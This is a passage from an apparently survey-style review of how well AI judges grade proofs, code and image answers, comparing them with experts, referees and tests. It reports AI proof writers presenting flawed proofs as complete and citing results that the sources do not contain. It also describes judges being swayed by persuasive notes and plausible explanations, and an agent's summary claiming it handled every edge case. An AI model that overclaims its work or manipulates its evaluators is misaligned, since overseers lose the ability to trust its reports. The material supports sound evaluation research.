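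All three judges became stricter, Llama the least. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall agreement with the experts stayed at about 82%, because it passed fewer bad proofs but failed more good ones. The researchers themselves say that DeepSeek-V3 applied the ban on advanced theorems, which is hard to reconcile with judges ignoring rubrics.

The two rubrics may also have been too similar to produce a large change. For one published problem, about paths through a network, both require the same sequence of sets, the same induction and the same counting argument, so most proofs should get the same grade under either. To find out whether judges follow a rubric, the experts would need to grade the same proofs under both rubrics, and the comparison should concentrate on proofs where the two human grades differ.

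### Competition proofs with a model solution

Results on competition mathematics are more favourable to AI judges. The Open Proof Corpus, a 2025 study with a large collection of human-graded, machine-written proofs, found that judges' accuracy was close to the rate at which human graders agreed with one another. *QEDBENCH* cites it among several studies that found judges overrating proofs. Both findings can be true, because a judge can make few errors overall and still overrate proofs in most of the cases it gets wrong.

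IMO-GradingBench, also from 2025, has 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. Each comes with a correct solution and an expert's grade from 0 to 7. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used it to test whether cheap open-weight models could replace expensive judges. All the judges saw the correct solution, and a score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The table gives results on a random sample of 200 proofs, with prices from May 2026.

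| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The two best cheap judges did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, at between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel tested whether they were more than five percentage points worse than the expensive models and found that they were not, even after allowing for the small number of problems. The table doesn't show which judge is best. GPT-OSS's 87.5% was the highest of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%, and DeepSeek overtook it on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The expensive judges ran only once, on the 200 proofs.

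Cheap judges may be less suitable for awarding partial credit. On the 200 proofs, Opus and Gemini ranked proofs by quality somewhat more like the experts did than the cheap models. But the cheap models did better on the full set than on those 200, and the expensive ones weren't tested on the full set, so their advantage may be due to which proofs were sampled.

According to the abstract, judges received "a human-grading rubric", but their prompt gave only a general description of four grades (incorrect, partial, almost correct and correct) and not the marking scheme for each problem. The result is evidence that cheap judges can use a model solution, but it does not show whether they can apply a detailed marking scheme. Without a model solution, they may fall behind expensive judges. Grayzel cites a study of that setting in which they trailed by about 10% in accuracy.

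### Requiring a unanimous vote

Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which the experts had passed. Under one rule, a proof passed if at least two judges accepted it, and under the other, all three had to accept it. Precision in the table is the share of passed proofs that the experts also passed. The two error rates are calculated from the published results.

| Judge or rule | Agreement | Precision | False acceptance | False rejection |
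|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 0.640 | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.716 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.815 | 10% | 19% |
| Two of three pass | 86.3% | 0.744 | 16% | 9% |
| All three pass | 87.9% | 0.855 | 7% | 22% |

Requiring all the judges to accept a proof, rather than a majority, cut the false acceptance rate from 16% to 7% but raised the share of good proofs that were failed from 9% to 22%. Before grading 600 proofs that had not been used to choose the judges or the rules, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would give the best overall agreement. It only tied with the other combinations on agreement, though it again had the highest precision.

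On ProofBench, a separate set of 435 competition proofs, requiring the judges to be unanimous raised precision to 0.887 but rejected about 41% of the good proofs. Gemma, the worst single judge on the first benchmark, was the best on ProofBench, and DeepSeek fell from best to worst. The stricter rule worked on both sets, but a developer couldn't have used results from the first set to pick the best judge for ProofBench.

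Part of the benefit of voting comes from repeating the grading. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS three times and required all three runs to pass a proof, agreement rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%. A model that occasionally passes a flawed proof by mistake will rarely do so three times in a row. Repetition can't remove an error the model makes every time, so combining different models may still be worthwhile.

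The precision of 0.855 also depends on how many of the proofs are good. If the unanimous rule kept the same error rates but experts would pass only 5% of the proofs, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.777}{0.05 \times 0.777 + 0.95 \times 0.068} \approx 0.37$$

Most of the proofs it passed would then be wrong. This matters for very hard problems, where few attempts succeed and people most want a judge to find the correct ones.

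Some of the remaining errors come from the grading scale. Of the 45 proofs that all three judges passed and the experts failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round these proofs down to 1 or up to 6, which is a pass. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Its reasons often depended on whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which is more a question of competition rules than of whether the argument is valid.

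### Research proofs and their referees

Research mathematics is a harder test, because only a few people may be able to check a given proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in February, after solving them but before releasing the answers. They left it to the community to discuss the AI solutions. *RMA* (2026) describes a later expert review of solutions to these questions. A solution counted as correct if every assigned expert accepted it, incorrect if every one rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise.

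In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new unpublished problems to four AI systems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. Thirty specialists formally refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each proof. The editors judged 5 proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. If the first two categories count as a pass, 17 of the 39 passed.

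The editors' summaries describe no proof that one referee would have passed and another failed. The IMProofBench evaluators disagreed much more often about whether a proof contained faulty logic. First Proof's referees had a clearer standard. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if a specialist could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't be rated below "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations. The referees also met in person and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

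The referees were grading the systems that wrote the proofs, not AI judges, but their reports show what a judge would have to notice. In a rejected proof about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a cited theorem as if it held at every starting point, when it holds only at almost every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions that together have probability zero, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. ChatGPT presented the proof as complete, and the editors say a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

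Other errors can't be found from the proof alone. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, the same model cited a proposition that was practically the statement it had to prove. It attributed the proposition to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such result. In a probability problem, two rejected proofs relied on lemmas that the cited sources don't contain. Referees noted that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would amount to an open conjecture. To catch these errors, as with legal citations, a judge would have to read the sources or know the field well enough to recognise that nobody has proved such a result.

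The amount of detail in a proof was a poor guide to where it might fail. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the systems often worked through routine steps in detail and then passed over the hardest one as a "standard argument". One rejected proof about matroids, which generalise linear independence, was clearly written until the crucial step, where a vague paragraph cited several important but irrelevant works.

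The best proof of the random-process problem, by the IMProofBench team's system ProofCouncil, took a different route from the human solution and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless. A judge that only compared proofs with the human solution would have wrongly marked it down.

The same system's answer to the probability problem is an even harder case. The question asked for which values of $p$ a certain inequality always holds. The human reference solution proved it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for $p = 1/k$ for every positive whole number $k$, and for $p = 2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. It also gave counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees asked only for minor revisions. Because the reference solution was also partial, comparing the two could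 not settle whether ProofCouncil's answer was good enough, and the referees had to decide that themselves.

### AI judges against the referees' reports

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) turned part of this material into a test for AI judges. The test has 16 proofs from the second batch, in which the referees had identified 24 errors. The judge has to find the errors as well as reject the proof, so it gets no credit for a right verdict with a wrong reason.

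They compared an ordinary AI judge, which reads the whole proof, with a method that first has a model rewrite the proof as small blocks. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning that connects them. The model then checks each block separately, taking the results of earlier blocks as given. Finally, it decides which objections are serious enough to count. The blocks are modeled on formal proof languages such as Lean, but they are written in ordinary mathematical English, and a language model still does the checking.

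An example from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this can help. An early lemma established that a set could not contain both a number $d$ and its negative, $-d$. A later lemma used it as if all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since a set containing 2 and −3 satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader can easily miss the change in a long proof, but it is much easier to see when the two statements are next to each other in a short block, and the judge caught it.

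Barkallah and colleagues also ran each method several times and counted an error if any run reported it, the same strict approach as Grayzel's unanimous rule. More runs find more real errors but raise more false alarms. On the First Proof set, the block method found more of the referees' errors than the ordinary judge did at every level of precision. The set has only 16 proofs, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

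On 200 competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the faulty steps with either method, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage in finding errors was clearer on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Those papers are much longer, which fits the idea that a judge loses track of a long argument when it reads everything at once. The count of false alarms on the research papers is an upper limit, because the benchmark lists only the errors that authors disclosed, and an objection that matches none of them may be a real mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

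## AI judges compared with tests and developers on programs

A program is easier to check than a proof because anyone can run it. Developers write tests that each give the program an input and compare its output with the expected one. Researchers usually treat a program that passes every test as correct. Good tests can show whether a program does what somebody asked for, but not whether a developer would call the code good, and maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test. To measure how closely an AI judge agrees with developers, researchers need people's opinions, as they do in medicine and law.

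AI judges now grade programs on both questions. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering, 27 of which covered generated code. Good tests take a lot of work to write and need a suitable environment to run, so a judge that could grade a program just by reading it would save developers much of that effort.

### A function that fails on an empty list

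Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the average of a list of ratings, or 0 if the list is empty. A model writes this Python code:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    """Return the average rating, or 0 if there are no ratings."""
    total = sum(ratings)
    count = len(ratings)
    return total / count
```

The function works for any list with at least one rating. For an empty list, it tries to divide by zero and crashes.

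A reader who sees clear names and a description that matches the request may not notice that the code doesn't match its description when the list is empty. An AI judge that only reads the code can make the same mistake, although a strong judge will probably catch such a familiar bug. A test with an empty list exposes the crash, but if the test suite contains only longer lists, the function passes and a judge that correctly rejects it is marked wrong.

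A developer could fix the bug and still write bad code. A version that returns 0 for an empty list would pass every test, but a colleague might still ask for changes if it names every variable `x` and has no description.

### Rejecting correct programs

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave AI judges more than 700 short Python programs and asked whether each one met its written requirements. The judges couldn't run the code and saw no tests. Every program was a correct solution from a public benchmark, so the right verdict was always a pass. The table shows how often each judge gave that verdict on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems.

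| What the prompt requests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict only | 52.4% | 59.1% | 78.0% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 22.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 11.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| A list of requirements, a check of each, then a verdict | 72.0% | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Summaries of the required and actual behavior, then a comparison | 85.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

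With the simplest prompt, the judges rejected 22% to 48% of these correct programs. GPT-4o accepted 18 of the 164 programs when it was also told to fix any it rejected, and 140 when it was told to compare the code's behavior with the required behavior.

The comparison prompt may have produced the higher figures by helping GPT-4o understand the code, or just by making it more lenient. Jin and Chen would have needed incorrect programs to tell the difference, because a judge that passed every program without reading it would score 100% on this test.

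They conclude that more complex prompts lead to more wrong verdicts, which they say contradicts the usual advice to have a model reason step by step. But most of the drop in scores comes from GPT-4o. On MBPP, another benchmark, asking for an explanation raised Claude's score from 56.9% to 66.1%. The lowest-scoring prompts also put the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so they don't test whether reasoning before a verdict does harm. The two prompts that put the analysis first mostly raised scores, with exceptions such as GPT-4o's drop from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP when it had to list the requirements first.

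### Telling correct programs from incorrect ones

A useful judge also has to fail incorrect programs. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities on CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions. Eight models wrote solutions, then judged their own code, one another's code and the benchmark's human-written solutions. The judges saw the task description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code, but no reference solution.

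GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. In the table below, test results replace expert verdicts. The average success rate is calculated from the two error rates.

| GPT-4-turbo | 1,405 Java functions | 1,281 Python functions |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 50% | 35% |
| False rejection | 28% | 54% |
| Average success rate on correct and incorrect code | 61% | 56% |
| Kappa with the tests | 0.21 | 0.10 |

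Random guessing would give an average success rate of 50%, so GPT-4-turbo did only a little better than chance. In Python it passed fewer incorrect functions than in Java, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. Some smaller models barely distinguished correct functions from incorrect ones. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B passed 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the incorrect ones.

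Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4-turbo's kappa stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 in Java and between 0.05 and 0.11 in Python. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 11% to 85% depending on the prompt. These results suggest that a prompt can greatly change a judge's strictness without improving its ability to tell good code from bad, although the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and prompts. DeLucia and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the rubric for medical answers.

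All of these judges are now old. The best judges of early 2026 did far better than GPT-4o on the correctness pairs described earlier. Those pairs test more than code, but current models would probably also do much better on CoderEval than GPT-4-turbo did.

### When the judge is right and the test is wrong

Treating test results as the truth can understate a judge's accuracy. A weak test suite can pass an incorrect program, and a judge that rejects the program is then counted as wrong. Tests can also check for something that wasn't in the request, in which case a judge is counted as wrong for passing a program that follows the request.

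Crupi and colleagues removed the most obviously flawed of CoderEval's 460 problems before they started. In 59, the reference solution failed the problem's own tests. Another 27 had tests so weak that a function could pass them by doing nothing or by returning a fixed value such as 0. Some of the remaining 374 problems still had unreliable tests.

The researchers then examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each judge. Among the false acceptances, they found three main causes:

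- In 37% of cases, the judge missed a bug, such as a missing check that the description had explicitly requested.
- In 32%, it didn't know that the function had to use particular parts of the surrounding project.
- In 27%, the description was ambiguous.

The researchers don't consider the ambiguous cases real failures by the judge. Many of the context errors are also excusable, because the judge didn't have access to the rest of the project. But lack of context doesn't explain the poor results as a whole, because the judges did no better when the researchers repeated the analysis with only the functions that had no outside dependencies.

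The false rejections are harder to defend. In a third of them, the judge criticized statements that weren't in the code or said the function lacked something it contained. In another 19%, it misunderstood what the code did. Other judges rejected correct code for being inefficient, which may be a fair complaint, but they were asked whether the code was correct. In a few cases, the judge was right because the function contained an error that the tests had missed.

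These percentages combine all eight judges, including several that did little better than chance, so they don't show how often GPT-4-turbo was right when it disagreed with the tests. To find out, developers would have to review a sample of those disagreements and write new tests for the disputed behavior.

### Injected bugs and harmless rewrites

Crupi and colleagues tested whether the judges understood the code they had accepted. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had passed and made two new versions of each. One contained a small automatic change meant to introduce a bug. The other behaved exactly like the original but was written slightly differently, for example with a renamed variable or a different kind of loop.

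Both judges rejected at least 88% of the versions with injected bugs, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. Both did far worse on mistakes that models had made when writing code. An automatic change often leaves a line that looks out of place, whereas a model that misunderstands a request can write a consistent solution to the wrong problem. A judge tested only on injected bugs may therefore look better than it will be in practice.

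GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% of those in Python. The researchers interpret this as inconsistent judgment of equivalent code. Some of the rejections may be random variation, because the researchers chose only functions that both judges had accepted and didn't have the unchanged versions judged again. If a judge accepts some functions by chance, it will reject some of them the next time, even without a rewrite.

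### Human-written code

Crupi and colleagues also report that judges underrate code written by people. They subtracted the share of functions that passed their tests from the share that the judge judged correct. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the eight models' Java code, but was −0.47 for human-written Java code.

The comparison between human-written and machine-written code is unfair as it stands. The researchers kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests, so a judge could not pass more of these solutions than the tests did, and its difference from the tests had to be zero or negative. Many of the machine-written functions failed their tests, so the judge could push the difference up by passing bad code.

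A fairer comparison uses only code that passed its tests. The −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written functions. The published error rates imply that it rejected only about a fifth of the machine-written Java functions that passed, so the gap remains when both groups are correct. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 72% of the correct human-written functions, and the five best judges rejected 45% on average.

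The researchers suggest that human-written code looks less natural to a language model. That's possible, but the human and machine solutions also cover different sets of problems. Every problem has a human-written solution, including the hardest ones, while correct machine-written solutions exist only for problems the models could solve. Code for harder problems may be longer and more difficult to judge no matter who wrote it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing human and machine solutions to the same problem when both pass the tests.

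An AI judge that rejects almost half of developers' correct code can make a model appear to outperform developers when it doesn't.

### CodeJudgeBench and misleading notes

CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, tests AI judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming competition problems: 2,103 pairs of programs, 2,409 pairs of repairs to faulty programs, and 840 pairs of tests. In each pair of programs or repairs, one program passed all its tests and the other didn't. In each pair of tests, one had the right expected output and the other had the wrong one. The judge has to choose the correct member of each pair without running anything.

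Jiang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 26 judges. They sorted its items into easy, medium and hard by how many strong judges answered them correctly. Low scores on the hard items therefore partly result from this sorting and don't show that developers would find the same items difficult.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used these pairs to test whether information irrelevant to the code can change a verdict. They left both programs unchanged but added a note about them to the prompt. One note described the first program's author as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant. Another described the first response as long and detailed and the second as concise. Other notes mentioned a well-known model, the preferences of 90% of developers, or a revised draft.

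The researchers ran every pair twice, once in each order, and the notes always described whichever program came first. The table shows the results for pairs of programs. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge and note | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second | Average accuracy | Chose first program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58% |
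| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, long answer | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B, confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, long answer | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% | 39% |

The note about tone made Qwen2.5-Coder choose the first program 92% of the time. Its accuracy therefore rose from 61% to 93% when the correct program came first, but its average accuracy across both orders stayed close to chance. Someone who tested only with the correct program first would wrongly conclude that the note had made the judge much better. The judge also became more consistent, repeating its verdict on the same pair 86% of the time instead of 59%.

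Qwen2.5-Coder had almost no ability to find the correct program without the note, so there was little to counteract the note's influence. Qwen3-4B had some ability, and the same note changed its choices by only about 9 percentage points. This fits the idea that better judges are harder to mislead, although two small models aren't enough to establish it. Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict in only about half of these comparisons, and the accuracies exclude the rest.

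Zhao and colleagues report that a GPT judge was also sensitive to the notes, but the published figures can't support that claim. On pairs of medium difficulty with the correct program first, Qwen3-4B scored 70.29% with no note, 63.92% with the note about developers' preferences, and 78.12% with a note that cited an expert handbook. The corresponding GPT scores are 88.00%, 81.63% and 95.83%, each exactly 17.71 points higher. In each of the nine combinations of task and difficulty, the GPT score for every note equals Qwen3-4B's score plus a fixed amount, except that no GPT score goes above 97.50%. Separate tests of two models wouldn't produce that pattern. The cause may be an error in preparing the table, but until the researchers explain it, the audit is evidence only about the two Qwen judges.

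The notes are artificial, but similar claims reach judges in practice. A coding agent may attach a summary in which it describes its change as a careful revision that handles every edge case. A developer can remove such claims before the code reaches the judge and run each comparison in both orders. In the averages above, reversing the order cancels nearly all of the apparent gain from the note about tone.

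### Project rules and readability

Developers also care about things that tests don't measure. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents complete 20 software projects, some from scratch. Tests determined 80% of each score, and a code review determined the other 20%. In the review, scripts checked for violations such as using forbidden libraries, and an AI judge checked for subtler ones.

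The reviews found problems unrelated to wrong output. Some agents finished the code but never uploaded it to the shared repository. Others changed files they were told to leave alone or gave the finished program the wrong name. Different systems ranked first on the two parts of the score. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 had the highest test score (76.7) and a review score of 82.3, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest review score (89.3) but only 63.8 on the tests.

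Several people reviewed the same submissions to check the AI judge. In 85.2% of cases, the judge agreed with the majority of reviewers about whether a submission broke an explicit rule (kappa 0.710). Together, these figures imply that the verdicts were split fairly evenly between violations and non-violations, so the judge couldn't have reached 85% by always giving the same answer. It agreed with the reviewers much more than GPT-4-turbo agreed with the tests on CoderEval. But its task is easier in one respect, because a judge can often point to the line or file that breaks a rule, while a bug may appear only with an input that nobody has mentioned.

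The 85.2% doesn't measure code quality, because a submission can follow every rule and still be badly organized. Lu and colleagues separately compared the judge with people on readability and report a strong correlation. This supports using the judge to rank submissions, but not to pass or fail them.

### Summaries and comments

AI judges also grade the text that explains code. Crupi and colleagues collected 1,163 short summaries of Java and Python functions, each written by the original developers or by one of five models. Nine people experienced in both languages rated the summaries from 1 to 5, with three ratings for each summary. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, first for Java and then for Python.

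| Quality | Human raters with one another | GPT-4-turbo with the median human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Covers what the code does | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Concise | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 |
| Easy to read and understand | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo agreed most closely with the raters on whether a summary of Python code covered what the code did. Comparing it with a median rating favors it somewhat, but it still judged summaries much better than programs. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are trained on so much text. Another likely reason is that a judge can compare a summary directly with the code, while judging correctness means working out what the code will do with inputs the judge hasn't seen. The smaller CodeLlama judges showed little or no agreement with the raters, and two of them gave almost every summary the same coverage score.

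The apparent bias against human-written code didn't carry over to summaries. People gave the developers' own Java summaries an average of 2.97 for coverage, compared with 4.68 for GPT-4-turbo's. As a judge, GPT-4-turbo gave them 3.26 and 4.81, both slightly higher than people's scores. On readability, it scored the developers' summaries 0.76 points higher than people did. A model's higher scores for machine-written summaries may therefore reflect the same preference people have, rather than a bias.

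Results are less encouraging outside English. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models write code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. People labeled 12,500 comments using 26 types of error. Language errors were up to 15.1 times as frequent outside English. AI judges agreed with the human labels better than the other automatic measures, some of which often couldn't distinguish a correct comment from random noise.

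Even so, the judges tended to be too critical and to miss important errors in language and meaning. Katzy and colleagues conclude that people still need to check these comments. They also cite a more favorable study in which an AI judge could replace one human rater on some software tasks, including grading summaries. In that study, agreement between different models helped predict which tasks were suitable. Developers could use this agreement to decide where to try an AI judge first, but they would still need human ratings in each language to check whether it works.

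## Why judges accept fluent answers that are wrong

Bad answers get past AI judges in every field covered so far. A common explanation is that a judge responds to how an answer is written when it can't tell whether the answer is right:

1. The judge doesn't establish whether the answer is correct, either because it can't or because nothing in its instructions makes it try.
2. It has to return a verdict anyway, and most judges almost never abstain.
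3. The verdict then depends on features that usually accompany correct answers, such as clear structure, confident wording, technical vocabulary, cited authorities and a coherent explanation.
4. A wrong answer with the same features passes.

The third step is partly reasonable, because these features do carry information about whether an answer is correct. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored models' answers to 40 rare diagnostic cases. Scores for diagnosis correlated with scores for communication (a rank correlation of 0.48) and more strongly with scores for the depth of the justification (0.69). The connection weakened when the researchers removed the most important clues from the cases. Diagnostic precision fell to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o-mini's communication score stayed at 0.88.

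### How to separate it from leniency and length

Two simpler tendencies could also let bad answers through. A judge might approve most answers however they are written, or it might favour long ones. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models the first tendency. The judge settles a share $P_c$ of answers correctly and passes the rest with probability $P_+$, whether or not they are right. Then

$$\text{correct answers passed} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+$$

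$$\text{wrong answers rejected} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

The two rates add up to $1 + P_c$, so anyone who has measured both can work out $P_c$ and then $P_+$. If a judge generally tends to approve answers, $P_+$ is always high. If it prefers longer answers, $P_+$ rises with the word count, and if it relies on plausibility, $P_+$ rises when the text appears to support the answer.

To find out which is at work, researchers can give a judge the same wrong answer in three versions.

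| Version of the wrong answer | If the judge approves most things | If it prefers length | If it relies on plausible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Passes often | Starting point | Starting point |
| With empty filler | No change | Passes more often | No change |
| With a plausible explanation of the same length | No change | Same rise as with filler | Passes more often than with filler |

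The test also needs to include correct answers. If an explanation leads a judge to accept more answers of both kinds, correct and wrong, it has made the judge more lenient. It has helped if the judge accepts more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

### The tendency to approve

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that AI judges have a general tendency to approve. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judged one another's feedback. Human experts labeled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Some of the invalid comments recommended a wrong fix, and about a fifth referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

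Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. By the formulas above, a judge that recognises exactly 96% and rejects exactly 25% settles 21% of cases and passes about 95% of the rest. It agrees with the experts on about 91% of comments, slightly less often than a judge that passes everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest rate of the 14 judges, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest rate. Its raw agreement score would therefore be one of the worst.

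This leniency hides differences between models. If 95% of one model's comments and 85% of another's are valid, a judge at the two limits passes 95% of the first model's comments and 93% of the second's. Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments, and letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9%.

Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness, but a judge with no wish to please would produce the same figures if it found few faults and passed every comment in which it found none. The study also didn't vary how the comments were written, so it can't show whether judges passed fluent ones more often.

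### Adding an explanation to a wrong answer

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran almost exactly the experiment in the table. They had 14 judges that can read images assess GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. Of these answers, 84 were correct and 96 were wrong. The judges saw the image and the answer, sometimes with an explanation of 80 to 100 words, but no reference answer.

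The table shows the average and four of the judges. Each cell gives the rate without an explanation and then with a plain one. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the published rejection rates.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 judges | 57.6% → 70.3% | 23.3% → 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% → 82.3% | 20.7% → 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% → 72.9% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
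| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% → 32.3% | 9.5% → 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 61.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% |

On average, judges rejected wrong answers less often by 12.7 percentage points when they saw a plain explanation, and by 13.8 points when they saw the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect, reducing rejections by 12.5 points. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the amount of rhetoric in an argument was not correlated with its effect.

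Length doesn't explain the result. Cai and colleagues also tried a text of about 75 words that mentions careful examination and key visual elements but contains nothing about the particular image. This empty text made the judges very slightly stricter overall. Judges accepted 10% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when given the empty text, and 36% to 39% when given a plausible explanation. The empty text was also the most formal, so learned-sounding prose alone was not enough to produce the effect. An explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter.

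Nor did the explanations make the judges much better or worse at telling right from wrong. In the guessing model, the average rates imply that $P_c$ went from 19% to 17% with a plain explanation while $P_+$ rose from 71% to 85%. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's discernment, $d'$, from its strictness, $c$:

$$d' = z(r_w) - z(r_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(r_w) + z(r_c)\right]$$

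Here $r_w$ and $r_c$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Strictness clearly fell, with drops in 12 of the 14 judges, but average discernment did not clearly change.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the feedback study, these formulas give a $d'$ of about 1.1, the same as for a judge at the limits of 96% and 25%. By this measure Gemini was only stricter than the others, but under the guessing model it settled more cases (37% against 21%). The published rates aren't enough to tell which model is right.

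Greater leniency still inflates the measured success rate. GPT-5.4 mini's true success rate is 47%, but the judges' verdicts would put it at about 67% when they see only its answers and 78% when they also see plain explanations. Most of the overestimate occurs even without explanations, so plausible explanations account for only part of the judges' leniency.

This also undermines the correction that Jain and colleagues propose. They estimate each judge's error rates from a few sets of human labels, then use those rates to adjust its verdicts on new models. On their data, this reduced the largest error to 1.2%. But the method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, and Cai and colleagues show that these rates depend on whether an answer comes with an explanation.

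### Judges that know the answer

Judges accept fewer wrong answers on questions they can answer themselves, but they still accept some, although the first step in the proposed mechanism suggests they shouldn't. On 70 easy questions, which the 14 judges answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Evidently, a judge that can answer a question doesn't always work out the answer when it grades.

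Telling ten of the judges to answer the question before grading raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by 13% in relative terms, and telling them to be conservative raised it by 25%. The results varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by one point.

The judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models might be harder to mislead when they can reason at length. But specialist answers usually combine conclusion and explanation in one text. When Cai and colleagues combined them, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test.

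### When a justification helps

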